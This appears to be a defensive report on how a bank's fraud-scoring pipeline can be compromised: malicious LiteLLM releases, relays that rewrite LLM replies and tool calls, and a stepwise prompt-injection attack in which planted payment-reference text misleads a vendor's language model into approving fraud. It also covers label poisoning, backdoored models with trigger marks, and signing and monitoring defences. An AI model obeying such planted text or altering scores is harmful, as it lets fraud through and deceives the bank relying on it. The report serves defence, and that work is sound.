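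A bank checking its own exposure can avoid the dispute by using the time window in LiteLLM's notice. According to the notice, anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may have been affected. PyPI and LiteLLM had deleted both versions by 16:00.

Firms that had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version were safe, as were customers who ran its official gateway image. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary on its incident monitor, reports that over 2,500 organisations were affected. A download or an exposure does not prove that a thief used what the malware collected.

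The March attack stole credentials, and none of these accounts shows that it altered a score or a model's reply. Malicious code inside a gateway could alter both, because the gateway handles requests and replies in decrypted form. If a bank's scoring client loaded a package containing such code, the code could change a score of 82 to 12 after decryption. The vendor's records would still show 82, and the bank would discover the change only by comparing its own records with the vendor's.

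### The same project, seven months later

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers compromised it again in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this attack to a master key that somebody had accidentally published in May. LiteLLM noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system for running AI agents. The attacker found a token there with full owner access to LiteLLM's code repositories, and used it to steal two engineers' tokens.

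Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens to act as both. At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, so a client that checked it would have accepted the package. The attack also affected the gateway images, which had been safe in March.

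Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the package. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. A bank that installs a package like this has only hours to replace every key the affected machine could reach, including the one for its scoring API.

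### Relays that change the reply

A relay decrypts a request before forwarding it and decrypts the reply on the way back. Encryption protects the data from outsiders on each connection, but not from the relay. An attacker who controls the relay can change a score, a recommendation or a tool call, and the reply still looks normal to the bank.

Liu and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 428 relays for language models. They bought access to 28 through online shops, including the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and found 400 free ones in public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen relays touched Amazon credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency using a planted key.

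Some relays hid their tampering in ways that a short trial would have missed. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes one that started altering instructions only after 50 requests. It also describes tampering aimed at sessions in which an agent ran commands without asking for approval.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much less in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 relays that took cards or PayPal and had English interfaces, and confirmed no malicious insertion in 3,332 replies. Four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden in the first round of tests, but none did in the second.

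The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues sent fixed, harmless, standalone requests, which would not trigger a relay that waits for a long session or a valuable credential. They also chose relays with ordinary payment methods, while most of Liu and colleagues' were free services of unknown origin. In both studies the large majority of relays showed no sign of attack. Nine out of 428 is about 2%, but that share comes from one unusual collection and does not estimate the chance that a bank's supplier is malicious.

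In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hostile relay can do. They let the model answer normally, then altered one field in its reply, such as the tool to call. On Agent Security Bench, a set of tests covering ten kinds of agent, this change misdirected agents on 89.1% of tasks, averaged over five models. Prompt injection placed directly in the prompt succeeded on 42.6%, and injection through data that the agent read succeeded on 28.1%.

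Luo and colleagues point out that the two attacks are not directly comparable. Planted text has to influence a model trained to resist it, but a relay changes the answer after the model has finished. The 89.1% also applies only if the attacker already controls the relay, and gaining that control is much harder than writing a payment reference.

Defences against planted text give little protection here. On the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, run with Claude Opus 4.6, the altered field worked 81.2% of the time, and adding the CaMeL defence lowered that only to 75.8%. CaMeL protects the agent's plan from outside text, but the relay can rewrite the plan. Luo and colleagues therefore propose that the model's provider sign its replies.

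Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, found the same weakness in four coding agents. They made 400 test cases of malicious changes to replies, and without extra safeguards none of the agents resisted any of them.

### How far this applies to a bank's direct link

Many banks connect directly to a scoring vendor. If the connection is encrypted all the way from the bank's server to the vendor's, nobody between them can read or change the score, so the findings on relays do not apply. The remaining risks are in the bank's and the vendor's own systems.

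A connection that looks direct may still contain a relay. A bank may send outgoing traffic through its own inspection server, which decrypts it. A vendor may put a content delivery company or a cloud gateway in front of its service. Identity-check platforms such as Entrust and Socure are relays too. Unlike an anonymous free relay, these companies have contracts, audits and reputations to protect, so the 2% figure is not a useful guide to their risk. But an intruder in their systems could change a reply in the same way.

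A bank's scoring client is in one respect easier to manipulate than the agents in these tests, some of which refused or failed to carry out the altered action. Ordinary code that approves any payment scoring below 65 will approve every payment whose score an attacker has changed to 12, unless the bank has added another check. It is uncertain how often an attacker can get into a position to change the score.

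The findings apply more directly to a bank that runs its own fraud agent through a model relay. In that setup, the relay could change the agent's decision about a score even if the score arrived intact from the vendor.

### A different model behind the same address

A vendor can replace its model without changing anything else the bank can see. Vendors usually do this for routine reasons, such as retraining on recent fraud. If the vendor does not announce the change, the bank may find its thresholds too strict or too loose without knowing why.

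Such changes are hard to recognise, as tests of language-model services show. Wu and colleagues compared relays' answers with those from the official service, then repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later for 35 pairings of relay and model. In seven pairings, a difference had appeared or disappeared. The comparison could not establish why, because altered instructions, settings or stored answers can have the same effect as a different model.

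An ordinary software fault can also stay hidden behind correct-looking replies. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged the instructions in some requests, which stopped a model provider from reusing earlier work. The answers remained correct and no error appeared, but customers noticed the problem because their costs had doubled or tripled. A client that pays a scoring service the same price for right and wrong scores would not have this clue.

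An intruder in the vendor's training or release system could install a model that gives a low score to any payment with a chosen mark, such as a particular email domain, and otherwise behaves as before. Every client of the vendor would then have the same vulnerability. If the mark lowered 50 scores from 90 to 10 among a bank's 1,000,000 daily payments, the average score would fall by 50 × 80 / 1,000,000, or 0.004 points. Neither the bank's daily statistics nor the vendor's accuracy tests would show a change that small.

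### False labels in the training data

An attacker can also change a model's scores without entering the vendor's systems, by corrupting the reports the model learns from. Suppose a vendor's training data contains 2,000 payments with a certain pattern, 400 of them fraudulent. The model should learn a fraud rate of 20%. If 300 of those frauds are labelled "genuine", the model learns 5% instead and scores the next such payment much lower.

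Someone with access to a case system could enter the false labels, and so could an AI agent if planted text causes it to close alerts as genuine. Organised fraudsters can get a similar result without access by making harmless payments that fit the pattern. If they make 6,000 of these, the same 400 frauds are spread over 8,000 payments, and the fraud rate is again 5%. This takes time and money, and it works only if the model cannot distinguish the harmless payments from the fraudulent ones.

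The attacker has to wait until the vendor retrains, but then has a pattern that works repeatedly. The bank's best clue is that customers dispute payments its own records describe as genuine. A vendor that learns from many firms can also pass one firm's errors on to all of them. False labels from another client are harder to notice because a bank cannot inspect its competitors' reports.

### Altered device-data code

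A vendor often supplies a script for the bank's website or a component for its app that collects details of a customer's device. A fraudster can fake the data from one device, but someone who alters the vendor's code can affect every customer who loads it. The altered code could report a hijacker's computer as the customer's usual one, which would lead even a model that hasn't been tampered with to return a low score. If the script runs on the same page as the login form, it could also copy passwords.

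A version number gives limited assurance of which code a firm will receive. According to Aqua Security, the attackers in the Trivy attack redirected 76 of one component's 77 version labels to malicious code, so firms that requested a release from years earlier received code written that month. The attackers also copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto the malicious code.

A website may fetch the vendor's script afresh on every visit, so an attacker's change reaches customers at once. A component built into an app usually changes only when the bank publishes an update, which gives the bank a chance to inspect it. In either case, the bank could detect tampering by noticing that the code no longer matches a stored fingerprint or has begun to contact an unfamiliar address. The scores might also look unusually reassuring, because more logins would appear to come from known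 devices.

### When the vendor's own language model reads planted text

A bank can keep payment references away from its own agent and still send them to a vendor whose language model reads them. Prompt injection then becomes a way to compromise the scoring service. If the vendor uses the language model to extract features for a conventional model, an attack could work as follows.

1. A fraudster makes a payment from a hijacked account and plants text in the payment reference.
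2. The bank sends the payment details, including the reference, to the scoring API.
3. The vendor's language model reads the reference and rates how suspicious the stated purpose is. The planted text misleads it into giving the most reassuring rating.
4. The vendor's conventional model combines that rating with the device, the amount and other inputs, and calculates a score.
5. The bank receives a normal-looking number below its threshold and approves the payment.

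The bank receives only a number, so a filter on the reply can't detect the injected text. A proof that the vendor produced the score and that nobody altered it would still be valid, because both are true. The vendor's systems have worked as designed, and no intruder appears in anyone's logs.

How much the score falls depends on the weight that the conventional model gives to the text. Many such models add up the evidence as a number z and convert it to a probability:

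p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the score is 100 × p, and the device, amount and other inputs contribute 1.0 to z. The text rating adds between −1.5 (for a very reassuring reference) and +0.5 (for a suspicious one). The table shows the results at a bank that requires extra authentication for payments scoring 65 or more and blocks those scoring 75 or more.

| How the vendor treats the text | z | Score | Result |
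|---|---|---|---|
| The language model reads it correctly as suspicious | 1.5 | 82 | Block |
| Planted text makes it look reassuring | −0.5 | 38 | Approve |
| Planted text makes it look reassuring, but the vendor lets text only raise a score | 1.0 | 73 | Step-up |

Planted text helps an attacker most on borderline payments. If the other inputs contributed 4.0 instead of 1.0, the score would fall only from 99 to 92 and the bank would still block the payment. A vendor whose language model produces the final score alone lacks this protection, because no other inputs can outweigh the model's error.

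The fraudster needs only the access that any customer of the bank has. The text could simply be a false statement about rent or a family loan. The fraudster learns which texts work by seeing which payments go through, and a text that works at one bank may also work at every other bank that uses the vendor.

Attack success rates from tests on agents do not show how often this attack would succeed. In most of those tests, the attacker had to make an agent take a forbidden action or leak data. Here the attacker only has to make the model misjudge a short text, which may be easier, but the conventional model then reduces the effect of that error.

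A bank may not know that its vendor uses a language model, because the API can look the same before and after the vendor adds one. The bank can keep planted instructions in its data from reaching the model by sending no free text, but it then loses whatever the text reveals about fraud. If it does send text, it depends on the vendor to limit how much a misled model can change a score. The vendor may also reach the model through an intermediary service, or relay, and a hostile relay could change the model's rating without any planted text.

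### Thefts, outages and falsified decisions

Publicly known incidents at suppliers have mostly involved stolen data. In 2025, attackers stole personal data on more than 5.6 million people from 700Credit, which sells credit reports and identity checks to American car dealers. The company said the attackers had broken into one of its partners and found an API that returned consumer records. In August 2025, attackers broke into Marquis, a supplier of marketing and compliance software, and took data on customers of more than 70 American banks and credit unions.

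Neither theft changed a score directly, but criminals can use stolen data to get lower risk scores later. A fraudster who knows a victim's address, date of birth and social security number can fill in an application that an uncompromised identity check rates as low risk.

Outages are a separate problem. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud service disrupted banks and payment apps in Britain and the United States. In September 2026 a defect in LiteLLM's gateway and two other failures together brought down one corporate customer's service, causing thousands of requests to fail. Neither outage involved an attacker. An outage leads to false approvals only if the bank's code lets payments through when a score is missing.

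None of the incidents described here is known to have falsified a bank's fraud score. The reasons to take the threat seriously are the access attackers have gained to similar software, tests such as Luo and colleagues', and the way scoring services work.

A real case could easily stay out of public view. Each false approval would look like ordinary fraud that the model had missed, and the hypothetical bank's model already misses 200 fraudulent payments a day. The bank cannot recalculate the score, and the vendor may not keep the inputs long enough to do so. American breach-notification laws generally apply to exposed personal data, so a false score alone might not require public notice. European banks report major technology incidents to their supervisors, who do not normally publish the individual reports. Neither the bank nor the vendor gains by telling customers or other criminals that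 the scores could be manipulated.

Such attacks may also be rare. To profit from a false score, a criminal needs hijacked accounts to pay from, other accounts to receive the money and access to the scoring chain, all at the same time. Stolen credentials are easier to turn into money, and the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release immediately tested them for access to AI models.

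## Checking that a score is authentic and unaltered

Most scoring clients act on any score they receive, so the bank first needs to know that the score came from the vendor, belongs to the right payment and was not changed in transit. An encrypted connection can establish this only if nothing between the bank and the vendor decrypts the traffic.

### What an encrypted connection proves

A bank's server normally connects to a scoring API over TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary websites. The vendor's server presents a certificate from a certificate authority confirming which key belongs to its web address, and proves that it holds that key. Outsiders on the network then cannot read the traffic, and any change they make to it causes an error.

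*RFC 9421* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), the standard for signing web messages, notes that TLS protects only a single connection. A relay splits the path into two connections and can change the score between them, even if TLS works correctly on both.

The bank can sometimes detect a relay from the certificate. If the bank's inspection server decrypts the traffic, the scoring client receives a certificate from the bank instead of the vendor's. But a content delivery company that works for the vendor usually holds a certificate for the vendor's address, so the bank has to ask the vendor where the encryption ends.

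### Proving who is asking

In ordinary TLS only the server proves its identity, so the vendor recognises the bank by its API key alone. According to a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, anyone who sees an access token of this kind can use it.

Mutual TLS removes that weakness by giving the bank's server a certificate too. The server proves that it holds the matching private key without sending it, so a thief who copies only the API key cannot use it from another machine. Malware on the bank's server could still steal the private key from a file, but not from a hardware module that never releases it. If a relay terminates the TLS connections between the bank and the vendor, each can verify only the relay's identity.

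Limiting what an API key can do and how long it lasts reduces the damage if it is stolen. A key for requesting scores should not also let its holder change thresholds, edit the list of trusted customers or file fraud reports. A key that expires after an hour gives a thief little time to sell or use it, though a fraudster could still test 200 versions of a payment in a few minutes. Short-lived keys also make the bank depend on the service that renews them, since scoring stops soon after that service fails.

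### A signed reply, field by field

A signed response protects the score itself instead of the connection. Only the vendor holds the private key that produces the signature. A relay can read the response, but if it changes any signed part, the signature check fails.

Suppose the bank asks for a score on the 4,800-euro payment from the earlier examples. The signature on the score relies on hashes, which are short values computed from data. Changing the data changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

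| Signed information | Value in the example | Where the standard puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the payment details | Computed from the payment number, amount, payee and device session | The request's Content-Digest field, which the reply's signature also covers |
| Score and recommended action | 82, block | The body of the reply, through the reply's own Content-Digest field |
| Model version | 41 | The body of the reply |
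| Time of signing | 14:03:07 | The "created" parameter |
| One-time number | 8842017365 | The "nonce" parameter |

The exchange has four steps.

1. The bank hashes the payment details, puts the hash in the request and asks for a signature that includes a new one-time number. It keeps a copy of the request.
2. The vendor checks that the details match the hash, scores the payment and hashes the body of its reply.
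3. The vendor arranges the signed items in a fixed order, signs the resulting text and attaches the signature.
4. The bank rebuilds the same text from the reply and its own copy of the request. It checks the signature with the vendor's public key, then checks the body's hash, the time and the one-time number.

An attacker at the relay could try to get this payment approved by changing the score from 82 to 12. If the attacker leaves the hash alone, it no longer matches the body. If the attacker also replaces the hash, the signature check fails. The bank must make both checks because, as Backman and colleagues warn, the signature covers only the hash, and a program that never compares the hash with the body would accept the altered score.

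The attacker might instead send the bank a genuine signed reply for a different payment, a 15-euro grocery payment that scored 4. That signature covers the hash of the grocery payment, so the check fails when the bank rebuilds the text with the hash of the 4,800-euro payment. The same check catches a relay that reduces the amount to 48 euros before the vendor scores the payment, as long as the vendor compared the details with the hash in step 2.

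An old reply is harder to recognise if the bank scores the same payment twice. For example, a payment might score 20 in the morning and 82 in the afternoon, after other banks have reported the device. The payment details and their hash are the same both times, so the morning reply would pass the hash check in the afternoon. The bank rejects that reply because it has the wrong one-time number and is several hours old.

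Finally, the attacker can delete the signature, which leaves an ordinary web reply that most software would accept. The bank's code needs a fixed rule requiring a signature from a known key on every reply from this vendor. Code that checks signatures only when they are present gives no protection. In all four cases the bank should treat the payment as unscored, not as low-risk.

The standard also allows signatures made with a secret that the bank and vendor share. An intruder at the bank could then forge scores, and a signature would not show which of the two produced a score. With a key pair, the vendor cannot convincingly deny a score it signed. *FAPI 2.0 Message Signing* (Tonge, Fett and Heenan, 2025) sets out rules for this in financial APIs, but they cover the messages that grant and check access, not ordinary replies such as a score. Authlete's *Class FapiResourceResponseSigner* documents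 ready-made code for signing ordinary replies. Its sample answers a request with no body, so a scoring vendor would have to add the hash of the payment details.

The signature check is most likely to fail because somebody turns it off. Developers do this while looking for a fault, and nobody notices because valid replies keep working. An attacker who damages enough replies could also push staff into disabling the check to restore service. Staff can test whether the check is on by sending the client a reply with an invalid signature and confirming that the client refuses it.

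### Signing only the fields that cause actions

Honest relays often rearrange a reply, such as by reordering its fields or removing spaces. This changes the hash of the body but not its meaning, so a bank that checks the hash would reject a genuine score. Luo and colleagues designed a signing scheme called sign-c for this problem. A program in front of the model signs the reply, and another beside the agent checks the signature.

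Sign-c reduces a reply to the parts that determine what the agent does: the tool calls in order, with their identifiers, names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. It leaves out ordinary prose and usage figures. It writes the selected parts in a standard form and signs a hash of the result, together with a hash of the request and the position in the conversation. In tests on 439 altered replies, signing more than the actions caused false rejections when a relay reformatted the reply, and signing less left alterations undetected.

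In tests, sign-c rejected every altered reply, including those on the AgentDojo banking tasks, and accepted all 694 genuine replies. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the median model call time of 17.8 seconds.

The researchers ran these tests on their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay, and used their own signing program in place of a model provider. The only harmless changes they tested were reordered fields and altered spacing. They did not test replies that arrive in pieces or relays that convert between providers' formats. Even for the changes they tested, zero failures in 694 replies is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. At that upper limit, the hypothetical bank could reject about 4,300 good scores a day.

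The delay would be a larger share of a scoring call than of a large language model call, because scoring is much faster. Even so, 2.97 milliseconds is only 1.5% of a 200-millisecond reply, which is acceptable. The choice of algorithm matters more at this speed. Luo and colleagues measured 57 microseconds per signature with the Ed25519 algorithm and found it 56 times faster than RSA with a 3,072-bit key.

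A scoring vendor that adopts this approach has to sign everything the bank's code acts on. If the vendor signs the score but not the recommended action, and the bank follows the recommendation, an attacker only has to change the word "block". Error messages need signatures too, or a relay could replace a high score with a report that the evaluation failed. If an agent reads the reply, a relay could also leave the signed score intact and add a prompt injection to an unsigned explanation, so the client should delete anything unsigned before the agent sees it.

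Some relays, such as identity-check platforms, do more than reformat the bank's request. They send a different request to their own supplier, and the supplier's signature covers that second request. To verify the signature, the bank would need the platform to give it a copy of the second request. The bank would then have to confirm that the name, phone number and other details matched those in its own request.

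### Relays that prove which code they run

If the vendor or model provider will not sign, the relay's operator can make the relay harder to abuse. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a relay for language models that handles readable traffic only inside an enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's operator.

The operator publishes the source code so that anyone can rebuild the enclave's program and calculate its hash. Before sending any data, a small client-side program sends the enclave a random number. The enclave's platform returns a signed statement containing that number, the hash of the running program and a hash of the connection's certificate. The client sends its data only if the enclave program's hash is the one it expects and the certificate belongs to the current connection. The enclave then forwards the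 request unchanged to one of a few addresses built into its program.

Xie and colleagues tested attacks that rewrote a tool call, substituted a malicious software package, made such changes only after a chosen trigger, or scanned for secrets. All four worked on an ordinary relay, but none worked on AEGIS. For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds, compared with 3.7 for the same relay without an enclave. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds.

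The bank must still trust the hardware, which in the prototype belongs to Amazon. The researchers excluded physical attacks and side channels, through which others have extracted secrets from some enclaves. The enclave also relies on public certificate authorities to identify the model provider, so an impostor with a fraudulent certificate could receive the traffic. The operator can still see the size and timing of messages and can refuse to forward them.

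The proof shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so somebody has to read its code. The core of AEGIS has 851 lines. When the researchers planted ten flaws in a small test version, one AI coding tool found eight and another found all ten. A relay that combines or converts data needs far more code inside the enclave. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and the nearest comparable open-source gateway has 10,434. The design therefore suits a bank that runs a fraud agent through a simple model relay better than one that buys scores through an identity-check platform.

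### Keeping malicious code out of the scoring client

Signatures and enclaves do not help if malicious code is running in the bank's scoring client, because that code can change the score after the check. The bank also has to control which software gets into the client.

The basic control is a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package a program uses. The installer refuses a package whose hash differs. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for recording packages, stores only names and versions. A version number is a weaker guarantee than a hash because a registry may accept additional files for an existing release. Willison (2026) reported in September that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. In *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, the software company Comet reports that it audited its own code after the March attack and found that lock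 files had fully protected the projects that used them.

A lock file protects the bank only until somebody updates it. PyPI therefore recommends waiting before installing new releases, for example for three days, so that others have time to find malware. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and the widely used update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the delay for them by default. Willison says such delays are probably the best current defence, though they work only if somebody else examines the release first.

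A signed build comes with a record of which source code and release process produced the package. That record would expose a package that an attacker uploaded directly, as in March, when the malicious code was in the published LiteLLM package but not in the public source. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* treats that mismatch as a main lesson of the attack. Vendors can also sign each approved model file and have their scoring servers refuse any other. This stops an intruder from swapping the file, but not from corrupting the training data before the vendor signs the model.

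A component inventory lists all the software in a system, including packages that other packages depend on. It lets a bank find out within minutes whether it runs a compromised version, but doesn't block anything. It has to cover developers' tools and build servers as well as live systems. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, notes that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft of secrets, so a server that only built software could lose them.

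Isolating credentials limits what malware can steal when the other controls fail. The machine that requests scores should hold only the key for that job, and the machine that builds software should hold no keys to live systems. Allowing the scoring machine to contact only the vendor's address also makes it harder for malware to send out stolen data.

| Control | LiteLLM release of March 2026 | LiteLLM release of October 2026 |
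|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Would have kept it out of systems locked to an earlier version | The same |
| Three-day delay | Would have kept it out, because PyPI quarantined it within three hours | Would have kept it out if somebody raised the alarm within three days |
| Signed builds | Could have exposed the direct upload, but LiteLLM adopted PyPI's system only afterwards | No help, because LiteLLM's own pipeline built and signed it |
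| Component inventory | Faster search for affected machines | The same |
| Isolated, short-lived credentials | Less to steal, and less time to use it | The same, though the attacker began testing stolen credentials within hours |

Lock files and delays would have prevented the most harm, and both are free. Isolation still helps when a malicious release gets past the other defenses.

### What a bank can do alone

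| Measure | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Lock files, delayed updates, isolated credentials and an inventory of the bank's own software | The bank alone |
| Mutual TLS and short-lived or restricted API keys | The vendor has to support them, and the bank has to use them |
| Signed replies | The vendor has to sign, the bank has to check, and any relay has to pass the signature on |
| Hardware-protected relay | The relay's operator, which may be the bank; the service behind it need not change anything |
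| Signed models, and signed builds and an inventory of the vendor's software | The vendor |

A bank can start with the first row of this table on its own. If a vendor doesn't sign its replies, the bank can't add the signature itself, so the best substitute until the contract requires signed replies is a direct connection to the vendor with no relay.

Even together, these measures show only who sent a score and that nobody altered it afterwards. If a replaced model, false labels, planted text or faked device data has already made the score wrong, the vendor's server will sign it anyway, and every check at the bank will pass. To catch a wrong score with a valid signature, the bank has to compare the vendor's scores with evidence from other sources.

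## Detecting false scores, switching to a fallback and repairing past decisions

A genuine vendor can send wrong scores without an attack. On 17 March 2022 Equifax, an American credit bureau, changed the code on a scoring server, and some models began to measure borrowers' histories from a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer finance regulator, found that Equifax had put test code into a live system and sold incorrect scores until 8 April. More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low. These were credit scores, not fraud scores, but a vendor's signature on them would still have been valid.

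Equifax began investigating on 22 March, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). Many lenders probably learned of the error much later. Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, announced on 1 June that the error might have affected about 12% of the scores based on Equifax data in that period. By then, Equifax had been sending correct scores again for almost eight weeks. Banks need their own alarms, because a bank that waits for its vendor to report a fault may act on false scores until the fault ends.

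### Why fraud reports come too late

A bank learns which approved payments were fraudulent mostly from its customers. These confirmed labels are the best evidence of whether the scores were right, but they arrive slowly. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a paper about a fraud model at the payments company Ant International, measured the delay for payments made in April and May 2026. Of the fraud labels that had arrived by late October, 65.5% came within 30 days, 85.7% within 60 and 93.9% within 90. It took 135 days to reach 99%.

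Card issuers can learn sooner. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) studied a system in which a large majority of defrauded cards were blocked within a week to ten days of the first fraud, but only 1% within an hour. Issuers are probably faster because they can block their own cards as soon as the customer calls, while a payment company has to wait for the report to reach it. Some reports come far later. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-665/23* (2025) explains that EU customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, but lose their refund if they know of the payment and delay reporting it deliberately or through gross negligence.

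Suppose an attacker gets 50 extra frauds in one day past the hypothetical bank with 1,000,000 payments a day. If labels arrive as quickly as they do at Ant, the bank will have received about 33 of the 50 fraud reports after a month. They would arrive at roughly one a day, among about 200 a day for ordinary fraud, so the bank would not notice them in the daily total. If the bank sorted reports by payment date, the day of the attack would stand out, but only weeks afterwards.

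False high scores are even harder to detect from chargebacks (refunds of disputed card payments), because a blocked payment cannot lead to one. If tampering raised the scores, fraud reports would fall and the scorer would seem to have improved.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for labels the blind period and lists seven kinds of evidence that a firm can use in the meantime. Four faster checks suit a bank that buys its scores: the distribution of the scores, known-answer probes, a second scorer and the bank's own rules. Banks and vendors have published much more about score distributions than about the other three. Singapore's supervisor included monitoring and third-party AI in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), a collection of good practices it had observed at selected banks.

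### The distribution of the scores

If the mix of payments is steady, the share in each score band should be steady as well. The usual measure of change is the population stability index. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call it something of an industry standard in credit scoring, where banks use such measures because they need no outcomes. The index adds up one term for each score band:

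PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the index is zero if no share has changed. Analysts customarily investigate values above 0.1, and Solozobov gives 0.2 as the typical threshold for a significant shift.

Suppose tampering makes half of the hypothetical bank's flagged payments, meaning those it steps up or blocks, look safe.

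| Band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 97% | 98.5% | 0.0002 |
| Step-up | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.0095 |
| Block | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0010 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.011 |

The index is about a ninth of the 0.1 alarm level, although flagged payments have halved from 30,000 a day to 15,000. Each term is multiplied by the change in share, and flagged payments are such a small part of the total that halving them barely changes the shares. Sorting payments into groups of similar size, as credit scorecards often do with customers, would not help. With ten equal groups, if the 15,000 payments moved from the riskiest group and spread evenly over the other nine, the index would be only about 0.003.

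If an attacker crudely forces every score low, two of the bands are empty and the formula requires the logarithm of zero. A program that skips empty bands would report an index of 0.0009, which would wrongly suggest that the scores had barely changed.

Counting flagged payments works much better. The bank normally flags about 208 payments in ten minutes. If payments were independent, chance would typically shift that number by about 14. Real traffic varies more, so the bank should compare each count with the same hour in earlier weeks, but a drop by half, to 104, would still be hard to miss. Counting step-ups and blocks separately for each vendor, country and payment type also helps, because opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, as du Pisanie and colleagues warn. An attacker could exploit this by raising some scores while lowering others.

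Some alarms will have harmless causes. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a new lender checks everybody's credit for marketing, and a model that counts recent enquiries then rates everybody as riskier. To find the cause, the bank can compare the scores with the data it sent to the vendor. If the scores fell while the amounts, payees and devices stayed much the same, the scorer is the likely cause. If a holiday sale changed the payments too, the scores may be right.

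Solozobov tested this kind of monitoring on a public set of about 590,000 transactions, using artificial changes and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of checks detected every change that altered the mix of transactions. It missed changes in the link between a transaction's features and fraud when the mix stayed the same. The test covered only three of Solozobov's seven kinds of evidence.

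Counting flagged payments would also miss the attack on 50 chosen payments, because it leaves that number unchanged.

### Known-answer probes

A known-answer probe is a test event that the bank sends to the scoring service already knowing the correct score range. For example, the bank might send a payment from a test account, using a device and payee that normally produce a score between 80 and 90. If the service returns 12, something has changed in the vendor's model, in the bank's client or between them. The probe has to go through the same software as real payments, or it will miss tampering in the client.

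Probes might have caught the Equifax error early. The score of a test record with a late payment about to pass a time limit should have changed once the payment passed that limit, but with the date stuck, the score would have stayed the same.

The formula for repeated attack attempts also works for probes. If tampering affects 1% of calls at random, the chance that 300 probes will catch it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Sending 300 probes a day means sending one about every five minutes.

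| Tampering at the hypothetical bank | Payments affected per day | Chance that 300 probes catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1% of calls at random | 10,000 | 95% |
| 0.1% of calls at random | 1,000 | 26% |
| 50 calls at random | 50 | 1.5% |
| 50 payments the attacker has chosen | 50 | Possibly zero |

If an attacker changes the scores on 50 random calls, detecting the tampering with 95% probability would take about 60,000 probes a day. Even that many could fail if the attacker changes scores only for payments to certain accounts, because none of the probes is a payment to those accounts.

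The table also holds only if every probe should score high. A probe with a correct score of 4 does not help detect an attack that lowers scores, so the bank needs a separate set of low-risk probes to detect false blocks.

No bank or scoring vendor appears to have published how it runs such probes. The closest research concerns language-model services, whose customers want to know whether the model they are calling has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a statistical test that must balance false alarms, missed changes and the cost of queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a low-cost test for relays. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that probes must look like ordinary traffic, since a dishonest provider could otherwise recognise them and route them to the genuine model. Its method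 compares the service with a full copy of the expected model. A bank has no copy of its vendor's fraud model, so it must estimate the correct score ranges from past replies, and those ranges will be wrong if someone was already altering the scores.

Realistic probes are hard to make for a fraud scorer. A test card that appears 300 times a day would look like fraud, so the bank needs many test customers with believable histories. The probes should stay out of the vendor's training data, but labelling them in advance would help an intruder recognise them, so the bank could send the vendor a list afterwards instead. The bank also has to revise the expected ranges whenever the vendor announces a new model.

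Some legitimate replies will fall outside their expected range. If each probe has a 0.1% chance of causing such a false alarm, a bank that sends 300 a day will have at least one on 26% of days. Repeating the probe and getting a normal score proves little, because tampering that affects 1% of calls at random would miss the repeat 99% of the time. The bank can learn more by asking the vendor what score it recorded for the original call. If the vendor's log has 84 and the bank received 12, someone or something changed the score on the way. If both have 12, the problem is in the vendor's system or the bank's expected range.

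### A second scorer

To detect tampering with the scores of 50 chosen payments, the bank needs a second score for each of them from another source, so that the attacker has to corrupt both. Scoring every payment twice would be expensive, but attackers who can change only a few scores will prefer large payments, so the bank can limit second scores to those.

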